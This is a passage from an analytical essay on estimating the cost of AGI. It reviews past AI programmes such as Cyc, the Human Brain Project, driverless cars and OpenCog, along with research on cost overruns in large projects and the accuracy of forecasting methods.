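The 1995 figures come from Lenat's *CYC* (1995), and the final figures come from *Obituary for Cyc*, which also gives a total cost of $200 million.

Lenat predicted the labour almost perfectly if the higher version of the 1986 estimate is right. If the lower one is right, he was off by a factor of six, which would still be respectable for a forecast of this length. His staff also wrote rules far faster than he had expected, reaching four times the planned 250,000 within eleven years and eventually 120 times. But the system never began learning the rest on its own, as he had planned. Lenat had estimated the labour of writing 250,000 rules quite well, but he had no way of knowing how many rules common sense requires.

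Funding an unfinished product was also a problem. MCC spun the project off as Cycorp in 1994, when it was still years or decades from a commercial product. Cycorp got its first large government contract in 1996, and twenty years later it was selling to banks and hospitals. *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes Cyc identifying a possible case of insider dealing from an organisational chart, using the stored knowledge that people who have sat next to each other have probably met. For each customer, Cycorp's staff interviewed experts and read the firm's documents, which is very close to the collection of local knowledge that Mahoney's estimate is meant to cover.

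Cyc's actual cost can be compared with Mahoney's estimate. "Parents are older than their children" has 37 characters. If that is a typical length, 30 million such statements contain about 1.1 billion characters. At Mahoney's rate of one bit per character, that is 1.1 billion bits, almost exactly the amount he allows for one person's knowledge. Dictating it at $5 an hour would cost about $93,000. Cyc cost $200 million, about 2,000 times as much, though the comparison is rough because the system may have worked out some of the 30 million statements for itself. At Cyc's price, collecting the knowledge of 7.2 billion people would cost more than a thousand quadrillion dollars. The choice of method alone can therefore change the total by a factor of thousands.

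### The Human Brain Project

In a 2009 talk, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said he could simulate a human brain on a supercomputer within ten years, and suggested that the simulation might be conscious. The European Union was then looking for "flagship" projects to help its computer industry catch up with America's. In January 2013 it chose Markram's project as one of two winners, each to receive about €1 billion over ten years. Society for Neuroscience's *Q&A* (2014) gives an estimated budget of €1.2 billion. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research grants, the project aimed "ultimately to emulate" the brain's computational capabilities.

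The row began within a year. Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. In July 2014 critics published an open letter to the European Commission, which eventually had more than 800 signatures. Some objected to the management. Others objected to the science, because they doubted that copying the brain's wiring would explain thought, just as copying a computer atom by atom wouldn't explain its software.

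A committee of 27 scientists looked into the dispute, and all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. They found that Markram and other board members had voted money to their own projects, and that Markram sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. In March 2015, The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* reported that the Commission's reviewers had told the project it absolutely had to avoid "creating unrealistic expectations". By then the project's board had voted to disband the executive committee.

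The new management brought back the research on cognition and gradually turned the project towards shared tools. Its main product is EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data, maps and simulation software. The project published more than 3,000 papers but did not simulate a human brain. Its models of individual patients' brains are part of a clinical trial of epilepsy surgery.

It also cost much less than planned. Research Professional News reported in 2015 that EU funding was shrinking and national agencies were reluctant to join in, even as the scientific goals were widening. The project received €607 million. In the official assessment for the Commission, Pipa, Chiappalone and three colleagues describe all of this as EU money, but Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* says only €406 million came from the EU. On either account, a table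 of cost overruns would show the project as almost 40% under budget.

The official assessment is very favourable. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) call the results impressive and note that the project beat its targets on 9 of 15 performance indicators. Several of those indicators count the institutions that use EBRAINS or give it data. They are sensible measures of the project's later goal, but they don't measure progress towards emulating the brain, the original aim for which it was funded. Pipa and colleagues quote that aim but never state plainly that the project missed it.

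Two participants were blunter. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac told Scientific American that he saw only "bits of the brain". The theoretical physicist Fred Wolf, who left the project after signing the letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years' work and didn't see one.

The promise of a brain in ten years may have come from pressure to make the proposal exciting enough to fund. Christoph Ebell, who became the project's executive director, told Scientific American that people in meetings kept asking for a more exciting proposal, and that everyone, including the scientists, then repeated the promises. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that the project would have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

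The project's ten-year length may also have had little to do with the work required. In *How Blue is the Sky?*, Frégnac (2021) argues that ten years is short enough for a sponsor to expect to see the result, but long enough that new technology might make the plan feasible. If that doesn't happen, the leaders can blame a lack of time or money. By 2021, the official end date of Blue Brain, Markram's older Swiss project with the same ambition, had moved to 2050.

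The other winner in 2013 was a project to find industrial uses for graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. It had the same sponsor and promised budget, but had faced no comparable dispute by 2015. Its researchers already had the material and were looking for ways to use it, whereas Markram's team was trying to copy the human brain, which nobody understood.

### Driverless cars

Unlike the other projects, driverless cars now have many paying customers, but they took much longer than almost anyone in the business had predicted.

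After the disappointment of Strategic Computing's vehicle, DARPA tried offering a prize. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile course across the Californian desert (DARPA, 2014), but none finished. The best got 7.5 miles before it became stuck on a rock, according to R&D World. DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million and held the race again in October 2005, and five vehicles finished. Google hired several of the competitors and started its own project in 2009.

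The companies then began to give dates:

| Who | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people riding in driverless cars within five years | Public service in part of Phoenix from October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in taxi fleets by 2021 | Ford closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | A taxi service in large cities in 2019 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022, ended after an accident in 2023 |
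| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | A million driverless taxis in 2020 | A small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

Brin's date was the closest of the four. The wait was eight years instead of five, and even then it ended only for people in one part of one city.

According to court papers, Google spent $1.1 billion on self-driving cars from 2009 to 2015. General Motors put more than $10 billion into its Cruise subsidiary before giving up on driverless taxis in December 2024, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo AI. Waymo, as Google's project is now called, has raised about $27 billion since 2020. In February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

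Waymo is a real business, but it is a long way from automating the work of drivers. Uber's customers took more than three billion trips a quarter in 2025, or about 250 million a week, so Waymo's total was less than 0.2% of Uber's. Here too, building the first working system is a separate achievement from automating a whole occupation, and Waymo has to map each new city and test its cars there before it can open.

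Off-road driving is taking longer. Strategic Computing set out to build a self-driving vehicle for the Army more than forty years ago. In 2000 Congress set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA (2026) announced in January that its latest off-road programme was ending and that the promise of the desert races "is being fulfilled 20 years later".

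### OpenCog

OpenCog is at the other extreme of cost. In October 2010, Goertzel asked for $25 million over five years to build his AGI toddler. In an earlier online discussion, he wrote that $10 million a year for a decade would be ample, and that with luck $1.5 million a year might produce amazing results in as little as three years. His estimates therefore ran from $4.5 million to $100 million. Unlike most people who make such forecasts, he also said in advance how large an error would change his mind. He would think the work almost as worthwhile if his timing was wrong by a factor of five, but a factor of ten would make him reconsider.

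In 2010, OpenCog had enough money for a handful of people for about two years. Goertzel estimated that he and his colleagues had built perhaps 40% of the design, much of it chosen to suit his company's paying customers. He warned that 40% of a brain doesn't give 40% of its abilities. He hoped a striking demonstration would attract investment, as Sputnik had for space travel, but he needed that investment to build the demonstration.

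By 2019, the earliest date for human-level AGI in the 2011 timeline, OpenCog's parts still didn't work together. In *The future of AGI*, Mahoney wrote that the component meant to connect them had scaled poorly across several computers and that OpenCog had no knowledge base. Linas Vepstas, one of its original developers, had come close to blaming the budget when he compared AGI research to astronomy, in which amateurs can do something with binoculars but important discoveries require a Hubble telescope.

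Nobody funded the plan, so the closest thing to a test of its budget is Goertzel's earlier company, Webmind. He had been refining the same design since about 1996, and Webmind had an AGI research team of 45 from 1998 to 2001. If the team stayed that size, it put in about 135 person-years, compared with the 165 in the 2010 plan. It didn't produce an AI with a toddler's abilities. Goertzel said the work had taught his team a lot about what not to do, and computers were much slower then, so a second attempt might have gone better. But I would not expect that on this evidence alone, which gave investors a reason to turn him down in 2010.

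### Fixed budgets and movable goals

Here are the six cases side by side, with Google standing for the driverless-car companies:

| Programme | Promised time and money | Spent | Position when the time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 10 years, no fixed total | $417 million | Working logic machines with hardly any users |
| Strategic Computing | $600 million for the first 5 years | about $1 billion over 10 years | No self-driving vehicle or pilot's assistant in service |
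| Cyc | 350 to 2,000 person-years | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | No learning by reading |
| Human Brain Project | 10 years, about €1 billion | €607 million | No simulated brain |
| Google's cars | 5 years from 2012 | $1.1 billion by 2015 | No driverless service open to the public |
| OpenCog | 5 years, $25 million | a small part of that | No toddler |

Hardly any of the public programmes overspent. Their sponsors set a budget and stopped when it ran out, so errors in the estimate affected what the programmes achieved rather than what they spent. A programme like this can finish on time and under budget but far short of its goal. We then can't use its final cost to correct an estimate for that goal, because the money paid for something else.

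Programmes usually changed their goals after they were funded. Early publicity for the Fifth Generation emphasised AI and computers that would be easy to talk to, but ICOT worked mainly on the machines and their programming language. Strategic Computing became part of a wider government effort on fast computers. Driverless car projects went from cars for everyone to taxis in selected cities. Some of these changes were improvements, and the scientists who protested in 2014 wanted the Human Brain Project to change more. But a sponsor who compares the final report with the revised goal will always find that the programme went fairly well. Frégnac writes that a project of this size is "doomed to succeed" once it has the money, because by then nobody can risk calling it a failure.

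Most of the programmes also chose their technical method at the start. ICOT chose logic, Lenat chose handwritten rules and Markram chose detailed simulation. All three choices were reasonable, but a ten-year plan built around one of them left no good way to respond when another method did better. The problem also affected hardware. Frégnac expected ordinary computers to improve faster than the Human Brain Project's brain-like chips, and Bibel had the same worry about the logic machines thirty years earlier.

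Driverless cars are the exception, because DARPA didn't tell the teams in its desert races how to build their vehicles, and the companies that followed competed with different sensors and software. Most of those companies lost their money. The American government's brain programme, which began in the same year as Europe's, also let many teams compete for grants, and it had much less trouble than the European one. Trying several methods at once costs more at first. Estimates like Goertzel's price a single design, so they leave out the cost of the designs that won't work.

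These programmes often had good by-products, some of which may have been worth the whole cost. Japan gained a generation of researchers, and neuroscientists gained a brain atlas. For someone estimating the cost of AGI, though, by-products count as progress only if a later project uses them. The desert races led to Waymo, but it is hard to find anything in today's language models that came from Cyc.

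### The missing success

Strategic Computing, Cyc, the Human Brain Project and Google's cars were all well funded, and all missed their original goals in the time allowed. Four cases are too few to show that large AI programmes always fail. If such programmes had an even chance of success, four in a row would still fail one time in sixteen.

The four are not a random sample either. People remember these programmes because they promised so much, and a programme that promises less is more likely to deliver and less likely to be written about. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins. Adding them would make the record look much better, but their goals were far narrower than AGI, so they may not belong on the list.

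The verdict on a programme also depends on when it is made. A history written in late 2022, when Argo AI was closing and Musk's million taxis were two years overdue, would have counted driverless cars as another expensive failure. Bibel asked for the Fifth Generation to be given more time, but another thirty years didn't help it. Nobody could have distinguished the two cases by their early results.

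All these programmes were also small by present standards. The Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing, Cyc and the Human Brain Project cost a total of about $2.3 billion, without adjusting for inflation. Anthropic spent that much on computing in about three weeks of the third quarter of 2026. The programmes' record is a poor guide to projects with a thousand times the computing power if they failed mainly because their computers were too slow, as Goertzel would say of the early neural networks, but a better guide if they failed because nobody knew what to build.

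The biggest gap in the record is large neural networks, the line of work that has come closest to a general AI system. Nobody planned it as one programme, so it had no overall budget or promised completion date and can't appear in a table of promises and results. Researchers worked out the main training method by the 1980s, and a small group in Toronto used two video-game chips to train AlexNet in 2012. Google engineers who wanted better machine translation designed the transformer in 2017.

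Nobody knows the cost of the approach that worked, either. Video-game players paid for much of the development of the chips, and people who wrote web pages supplied the text for free. Anyone estimating the cost in 1990 would have needed to include both contributions but would probably have overlooked them.

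## Cost and schedule overruns in large projects

The public AI programmes rarely went over budget, because their sponsors could stop when the money ran out. A government with a half-built bridge has little choice but to pay to finish it, so its estimating mistakes end up in the final cost. Researchers have now measured these mistakes in thousands of projects.

The usual measure is the cost overrun, the percentage by which the actual cost exceeds the cost estimated at the decision to build, with both in the same year's prices. If a bridge estimated at $100 million costs $134 million, the overrun is 34%.

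### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy in 1979. People who plan a project imagine its steps going roughly as planned, so they underestimate the time and money it will take, even when they know that most similar projects ran late. They can make this mistake even when they have no one to impress with a low estimate. In a 1994 study by the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took about 55.

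The rival explanation is strategic misrepresentation, or deliberately understating the cost. According to *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), promoters do this because people accept a low estimate more easily. The paper proposes that bias comes mainly from psychology in small projects and mainly from politics in large ones, which get attention from senior decision-makers.

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) tried to determine why cost estimates were too low, using 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. They found that 86% of the projects cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. If the errors were honest technical ones, estimates should have been too high about as often as too low. If the errors came from optimism, forecasters should have learned from experience, but overruns were as large as they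 had been 70 years earlier. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, though they said they had not finally proved it.

Even if completed projects go over budget much more often than under, that still doesn't rule out honest error, because governments may favor projects with low estimates. Suppose ten cities each propose a tram line that will really cost $1 billion, and their honest estimates miss by up to 30% in either direction. If the government funds the three with the lowest estimates, all three will probably go over budget, although nobody lied or was too optimistic. This would keep happening as long as estimates varied and governments preferred low ones.

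Interviews are better evidence of lying. In the 1980s the planning professor Martin Wachs interviewed people who had worked on American public transport projects, and in case after case they told him they had to "cook" their forecasts to get a project started. One planner had repeatedly lowered the projected costs and raised the projected passenger numbers to please a local politician. When the project was built and did badly, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Wachs's sample was small, but Flyvbjerg heard similar accounts in interviews more than a decade later.

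It is sometimes hard to tell whether a low estimate was a mistake or a lie. In 1987 the company building the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for the unexpected, and the tunnel then cost twice the forecast. The directors may have known better, or they may have believed their own plan. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) treats the two explanations as complementary. The difference still matters when correcting an estimate, because a planner who is honestly mistaken may welcome the correction, while one who is lying will look for a way around it.

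### How often projects meet their plans

Flyvbjerg told CleanTechnica (2024) that the original 258 projects had grown into a database of over 16,000. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, these come from more than 20 fields and 136 countries and go back to 1910. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner published the main results in their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, and summarised them for the Next Big Idea Club:

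- Nearly 48% of projects finish on budget.
- About 8.5% finish on budget and on time.
- About 0.5% finish on budget and on time and deliver the benefits their planners promised.

Keeping to the budget seems to be easier than finishing on time or delivering the expected benefits. Of the projects that stay within budget, fewer than one in five also finish on time. Only about one in seventeen of the projects that do both also deliver the benefits.

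The 48% is higher than the figure in the 2002 study, in which only 14% of projects kept within their estimates. That study covered only transport, while the larger database includes information technology (IT) projects, which meet their budgets much more often.

The type of project makes an enormous difference to the average overrun:

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Where the figure comes from |
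|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book |
| Olympic Games | 157% | the book |
| Nuclear power | 120% | the book |
| IT | 80% | a 2022 study of 4,677 projects |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | the book |
| Rail | 45% | the 2002 transport study |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | the 2002 transport study |
| Roads | 20% | the 2002 transport study |
| Fossil-fuel power | 16% | the book |
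| Wind power | 13% | the book |
| Solar power | 1% | the book |

The book's first two figures appear in *The sobering reality of project cost overruns*, on Lewis Lin's website. Its power and dam figures appear in *How big energy projects get done*, a post on an investors' forum. Nuclear power stations also take 65% longer than planned, according to a passage from the book reproduced in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail*.

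Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to modularity, building something out of many identical parts. A solar farm is the same panel installed thousands of times, so its builders soon find out what each one costs. A nuclear power station is a single complicated machine, often different from the last one built, and almost everything in it has to be right before it can produce any power.

The averages cover only completed projects. A power station that its owners abandoned after spending $9 billion doesn't count as an overrun, because it has no final cost. Leaving out abandoned projects probably makes the averages too low, and would matter even more for research, where many attempts never produce anything that works.

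### Why IT averages are unreliable

For IT projects, even a correct average can be a bad guide. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) draws on records of 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from American government agencies, through freedom of information requests. The rest came from companies, though only 29 of the 367 that the researchers approached agreed to take part. Both estimated and actual costs were available for 4,677 projects.

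The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate because a few went far over budget. The worst was a small piece of customised software that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. *Author's clarification* (2023), a short correction to the article, reports that 1,870 of the 4,677 projects went over budget and that 495, or about one in nine of all the projects, cost more than double their estimates.

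Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found much the same in public-sector IT. The typical project was on budget but 24% late. If cost overruns had followed a bell curve, nearly 99% of projects would have finished between 30% under and 25% over budget, but 18% went over by more than 25%.

The 2022 study describes the worst cases with a power law. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimates, the share that cost more than x times the estimate is

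share = (x ÷ 2)^−(α − 1)

where α measures how quickly extreme cases become rare. A lower α means a fatter tail, and the best fit was 2.3. The table compares x with the number of projects the formula predicts.

| Cost, as a multiple of the estimate | Share of the projects that more than doubled | Expected number out of 495 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 41% | 201 |
| More than 20 | 5% | 25 |
| More than 200 | 0.25% | about 1 |

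At least two projects actually cost more than 200 times their estimates, so the formula isn't exaggerating.

To see what this does to the average, sort the projects into bands: those that cost 2 to 4 times their estimates, those that cost 4 to 8 times, and so on. Each band holds about 41% as many projects as the one before, but the overruns in it are about twice as large. It therefore adds about 81% as much to the total. The additions shrink, so they have a finite sum, and the average cost of a project in the tail is

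2 × (α − 1) ÷ (α − 2) = 8.7 times the estimate

If α were 2, each band would hold half as many projects as the one before, at twice the cost. Every band would then add the same amount, so the total would grow without limit, and the formula would divide by zero. For any α of 2 or less, there is no finite average to use in correcting an estimate. Each larger sample would tend to contain a new worst case big enough to raise the calculated average again.

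Even at 2.3, a small sample gives a misleading average. Half of the 8.7 comes from projects that cost more than 20 times their estimates, and only about 25 of the 4,677 projects did. A company with records of 50 past projects has about a three-in-four chance of having no such project among them. It would typically calculate an average overrun of about 35%, when the true figure is 80%, and would wrongly think it had allowed for the risk.

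The real tail may be fatter than this. For projects that cost more than about seven times their estimates, the fitted α falls below 2, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that IT project overruns have no finite average. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) finds that IT is the only one of 23 project types for which this is true.

The true average cost overrun for software projects must be finite, because eventually the money runs out or somebody cancels the project. Its size depends on how long sponsors keep paying, which the 2022 data can't show because they leave out cancelled projects.

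The same study suggests that IT has such extreme cases because a problem in one component can spread to others that are connected to it. The study simulated a system of 300 components, half of them connected to no others and one connected to 75. A problem in a single component spread along the connections, and over 5,000 runs the total costs followed a power law with an α of 2.5. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the simulation allowed the first component to cost up to 281 times its estimate, a range taken from the real data, and nobody has checked how problems spread through the projects in the sample.

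It is also unclear whether long IT projects are riskier. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each extra year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk, but the larger 2022 study found no significant difference between short, medium and long projects. Neither result is strong evidence about a project that lasts three decades, as Mahoney's might.

### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky suggested correcting for the planning fallacy by starting from what happened to similar projects. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sets this out in five steps:

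1. Choose a reference class of past, comparable projects.
2. Record how they turned out.
3. Make your own estimate of where the new project will fall among them.
4. Judge how well estimates like yours have predicted results in the past, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Move your estimate towards the average of the class. The less reliable such estimates have been, the further you move it.

Suppose a planner expects no overrun, similar projects overran by 50% on average, and the planner's forecasts have a reliability of 0.4. The corrected forecast is an overrun of 50 + 0.4 × (0 − 50), or 30%.

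For large projects, Flyvbjerg's group uses a simpler version that skips the planner's own prediction. The sponsor decides what risk of exceeding the budget is acceptable, and the overruns on similar past projects determine how much to add to the estimate. For example, a city plans a tunnel estimated to cost $1 billion and finds ten similar tunnels. Their overruns, from lowest to highest, were −5%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 100% and 250%.

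| Acceptable risk of going over | Overrun to read off | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | the fifth, 20% | $1.2 billion |
| 20% | the eighth, 60% | $1.6 billion |
| 10% | the ninth, 100% | $2 billion |

The average overrun for the ten tunnels is 51.5%. If the worst tunnel had overrun by 1,000% instead of 250%, the average would rise to 126.5%, but none of the budgets in the table would change. Percentiles like these work even when the tail is so fat that there is no average. But they don't show how large the overruns could be in the remaining 10% or 20% of cases, and with only ten tunnels, each percentile depends on a single project.

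Sponsors of very large projects usually accept a 20% risk of overrun, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues. A sponsor with many projects can budget for the average instead, since savings on some will pay for overruns on others. That is reasonable for roads but would be dangerous for IT, where one project's overrun can use up the savings from hundreds of others.

Reference class forecasting seems to improve forecasts. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors refer to a dozen independent evaluations that support it, but they name only nine publications, three of which involve the same researcher, Jordy Batselier. In one of these, Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared forecasting methods on real construction projects, and reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time. Flyvbjerg helped to develop the method and advises governments on its use, so the list may be skewed towards favourable evaluations.

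A single project can't show whether a forecasting method works. The planners of Edinburgh's tram line began with a forecast that had a 20% risk of being too low, and the line went over it. Critics counted this as a failure of the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that one in five such forecasts should be too low, and that the planners had gone back to conventional estimates anyway. The first point is correct, but it makes the method hard to test. Even if the forecasts were accurate, ten such projects would have about a 12% chance of at least four overruns, twice the expected number.

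Standard corrections can also encourage the underestimates they are meant to correct. *Planning for the planning fallacy* points out that contractors who know their estimates will get a 25% uplift could underestimate by another 20%. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), the method has little potential where planners mislead on purpose, because nobody there wants an accurate forecast. It proposes combining better forecasts with accountability, including stopping projects whose promoters have inflated the benefits.

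### The argument over baselines and samples

The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have attacked this whole body of work. In TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, they argue that costs rise mainly because projects change between the first idea and the finished work, and that there is no empirical evidence for delusion or deception. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* gives them some support, identifying design changes, added scope and rising prices as recurring explanations in reviews of large projects. Projects with large overruns almost always differ in some way from what their planners originally costed.

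Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also object to measuring overruns from the decision to build. Suppose a government approves a railway at an estimated $100 million, signs a contract for $130 million two years later when the design is more detailed, and ends up paying $140 million. The overrun is 40% from the first estimate but less than 8% from the contract. *The cost performance of transportation projects* (Love, Sing and colleagues, 2019) uses records from a public authority in Hong Kong to compare estimates from different stages with the final accounts. *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) calls the evidence for the planning fallacy a product of faulty methods.

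Flyvbjerg and his co-authors reply that the right baseline depends on the question. Comparing the final cost with the contract price shows how well the builders did, but the government has already committed itself by the time the contract is signed. To find out whether it knew what it was agreeing to, we have to compare the final cost with the estimate it had when it agreed. I think they are right, but people who quote the average overruns as a measure of how badly builders perform are misusing them.

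Flyvbjerg and his supporters accept that designs change and that this raises costs. They argue that planners know this and still leave it out of their estimates, project after project. But if every failure to foresee a change counts as bias, it is hard to imagine an overrun that would count against their theory.

The critics have a stronger case about the sample. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors included only projects with usable data, and they acknowledge in the 2002 study that these probably don't represent all transport projects. They argue that the true overruns are probably larger, because organisations that keep good records tend to manage their projects well, and those with embarrassing results have reason to hide them. This is plausible, but the sample could also overstate overruns if notorious failures attract more investigation. The researchers also answer that their main results are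 statistically significant, which means the pattern is unlikely to be chance but doesn't show that the sample is representative. Outsiders can't easily check, because many organisations supplied their data on condition that it stay confidential.

The dispute over a study by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, shows how much these choices matter. Of the 51 projects that Grattan's researchers examined themselves, 65% went over budget, and the average overrun across all 51 was 52%. In a consultancy's database of 542 projects, which the study also used, 34% went over budget and the average overrun was 24%. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited the study as evidence that most projects come in close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that Grattan's researchers had removed 56 of the most extreme projects from the larger set and had assumed no early overrun wherever early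 figures were missing. They also pointed to one of Love's own papers, in which 55 of 58 Australian transport projects had overrun. Both sides therefore seem to agree that overruns are common, but they disagree about their size and cause.

### Hirschman's defence of ignorance

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating a project's difficulties could be a good thing. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he described a "Hiding Hand" that conceals these difficulties from planners, who would never begin if they knew about them. Once the planners are committed, they have to find solutions, and they turn out to be more inventive than they expected, so the result is as good as they had hoped or better.

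The Sydney Opera House cost about 15 times its estimate and became one of the most famous buildings in the world. An honest estimate might have stopped it from being built, so cases like this make underestimating costs look attractive.

*The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) treats Hirschman's idea as the planning fallacy on a larger scale, usually without the good outcome he described. The same optimism that hides a project's costs can also exaggerate its benefits. Flyvbjerg's later reply to Hirschman's defenders, *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), accepts that benefits sometimes grow by more than costs. But Hirschman claimed to describe the typical project, and the typical project costs more and delivers less than its planners promised. The 2002 study adds that money spent on an underestimated project could have gone to a better one, and that this loss goes unnoticed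 because the better project was never built.

Flyvbjerg has the better argument about typical projects. Hirschman's idea is harder to dismiss for research projects, whose benefits often appear elsewhere and many years later. DARPA's desert races led to a driverless taxi industry, but a comparison of promised and actual benefits made in 2006 would not have included it.

### Two big science projects

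ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has one of the longest delays of any current project. It is supposed to produce energy by fusing deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. Its planned dates have moved three times:

| Schedule | First plasma | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018 | 2026 |
| 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 |
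| 2016 | end of 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | dropped, with research operation from 2034 | 2039 |

The first two rows come from World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*, and the third from slides by ITER's Alain Becoulet. The dates for first plasma are not quite comparable. According to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*, the 2016 plan called for a brief, low-energy test, while the new plan begins with research on a more complete machine. The dates for operation with deuterium and tritium are a better guide. When construction began in 2010, this operation was scheduled to start in 17 years, and in 2024 it was still 15 years away.

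Nuclear Engineering International attributes part of ITER's latest delay to repairs and to changing the reactor's inner wall from beryllium to tungsten. By mid-2024 the new plan had added about €5 billion to the cost, according to The Fusion Report's *Is ITER Even Relevant Anymore?*. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi (2025), reported that its governing council had given overall approval to the new schedule but had approved the costs only through 2028, subject to the member governments' agreement.

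In November 2025, ITER (2025) announced that it was somewhat ahead of schedule and spending less than expected, and in June 2026 its council again praised the project's progress. Both statements are relative to the 2024 plan. Because a project that is 13 years late can still be ahead of a revised schedule, there is good reason to measure overruns against the original baseline.

The Human Genome Project, which set out to read the complete sequence of human DNA, is known by contrast for finishing early and under budget. NHGRI, the American institute that led much of the work, says the project was originally projected to cost $3 billion and take 15 years. It formally began in 1990 and was declared complete in April 2003, about two years early.

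The official figures don't clearly support the claim that the Human Genome Project came in under budget. NHGRI says only that the final cost was close to $3 billion and that precise accounting is difficult. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* lists American funding by year, which totals $3.8 billion from 1988 to 2003. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, the spending from 1991 onward comes to about $3 billion in 1991 dollars, while Lab Manager gives $2.7 billion. American spending was therefore on budget or up to 10% under. Other countries' contributions would add to the total.

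Whether the project met its schedule also depends on definitions. Counted from 1988, when funding began, it took the full 15 years. The 2003 sequence also left out about 8% of the genome, which scientists could not read with the methods of the time and completed only in 2022. The result was still remarkable for a plan that relied on technology nobody had yet developed.

Part of the explanation may be that the work could be divided. Laboratories in several countries read separate pieces of DNA in much the same way, so with practice they got better at it and their costs fell, as happens with builders of solar farms. ITER's builders, by contrast, have to make one machine in which every large part fits the others. The genome budget was also flexible. Sequencing was only a small fraction of it, and the rest paid for things like mouse studies and ethics research, which the managers could expand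 or cut without missing the main goal.

### Plans without a design

Overrun statistics are useful for correcting a plan that has a design and a budget. The data centres that AI companies are building have both, so their investors could use the statistics directly. Goertzel's $25 million plan more or less had both too. If it behaved like the IT projects in the 2022 study, it had about a 60% chance of keeping to its budget and a one in nine chance of costing more than $50 million. Even the worst overrun in the sample would have brought it to only $7 billion. But the projects in the study had all been completed, and nearly all were for kinds of software that somebody already knew how to write, so they may not belong in the same class as an AGI.

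Mahoney's estimate of $1 quadrillion is not based on a design detailed enough to build from, and nobody has decided to build the system. Overruns measure how much costs rise after planners have settled what to build, but for full automation of labour, most of the uncertainty is about what to build. Multiplying the estimate by the average IT overrun, to get $1.8 quadrillion, would only adjust the same guess using data from unrelated projects.

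The statistics also can't show that a quadrillion is too high. Projects sometimes cost far less than planned, and one project in the IT study cost about a seven-hundredth of its estimate. But these databases include an estimate only if somebody accepted it and finished the project. When an estimate is far too high, usually nobody builds the project, so nobody finds out what it would have cost.

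## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

A dated forecast is easier to check than a cost estimate, because the date arrives even if nobody builds the technology. Several groups have checked how many old technology forecasts came true. For forecasts made more than ten years ahead, they report success rates from 14% to 76%, and much of that difference comes from what each group counted as a success.

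### Two thousand old forecasts

In 2012 Carie Mullins of the consultancy Tauri Group finished a study for the US Defense Department on which forecasting methods worked best. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the researchers extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. They judged 2,092 specific enough to check, but could establish what had happened for only 1,055. Those whose outcomes they could not establish may well include more failures, since an event that never happened leaves few records.

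*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau, Mullins and colleagues, 2013) tested nine factors that might affect accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 2000 about 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013.

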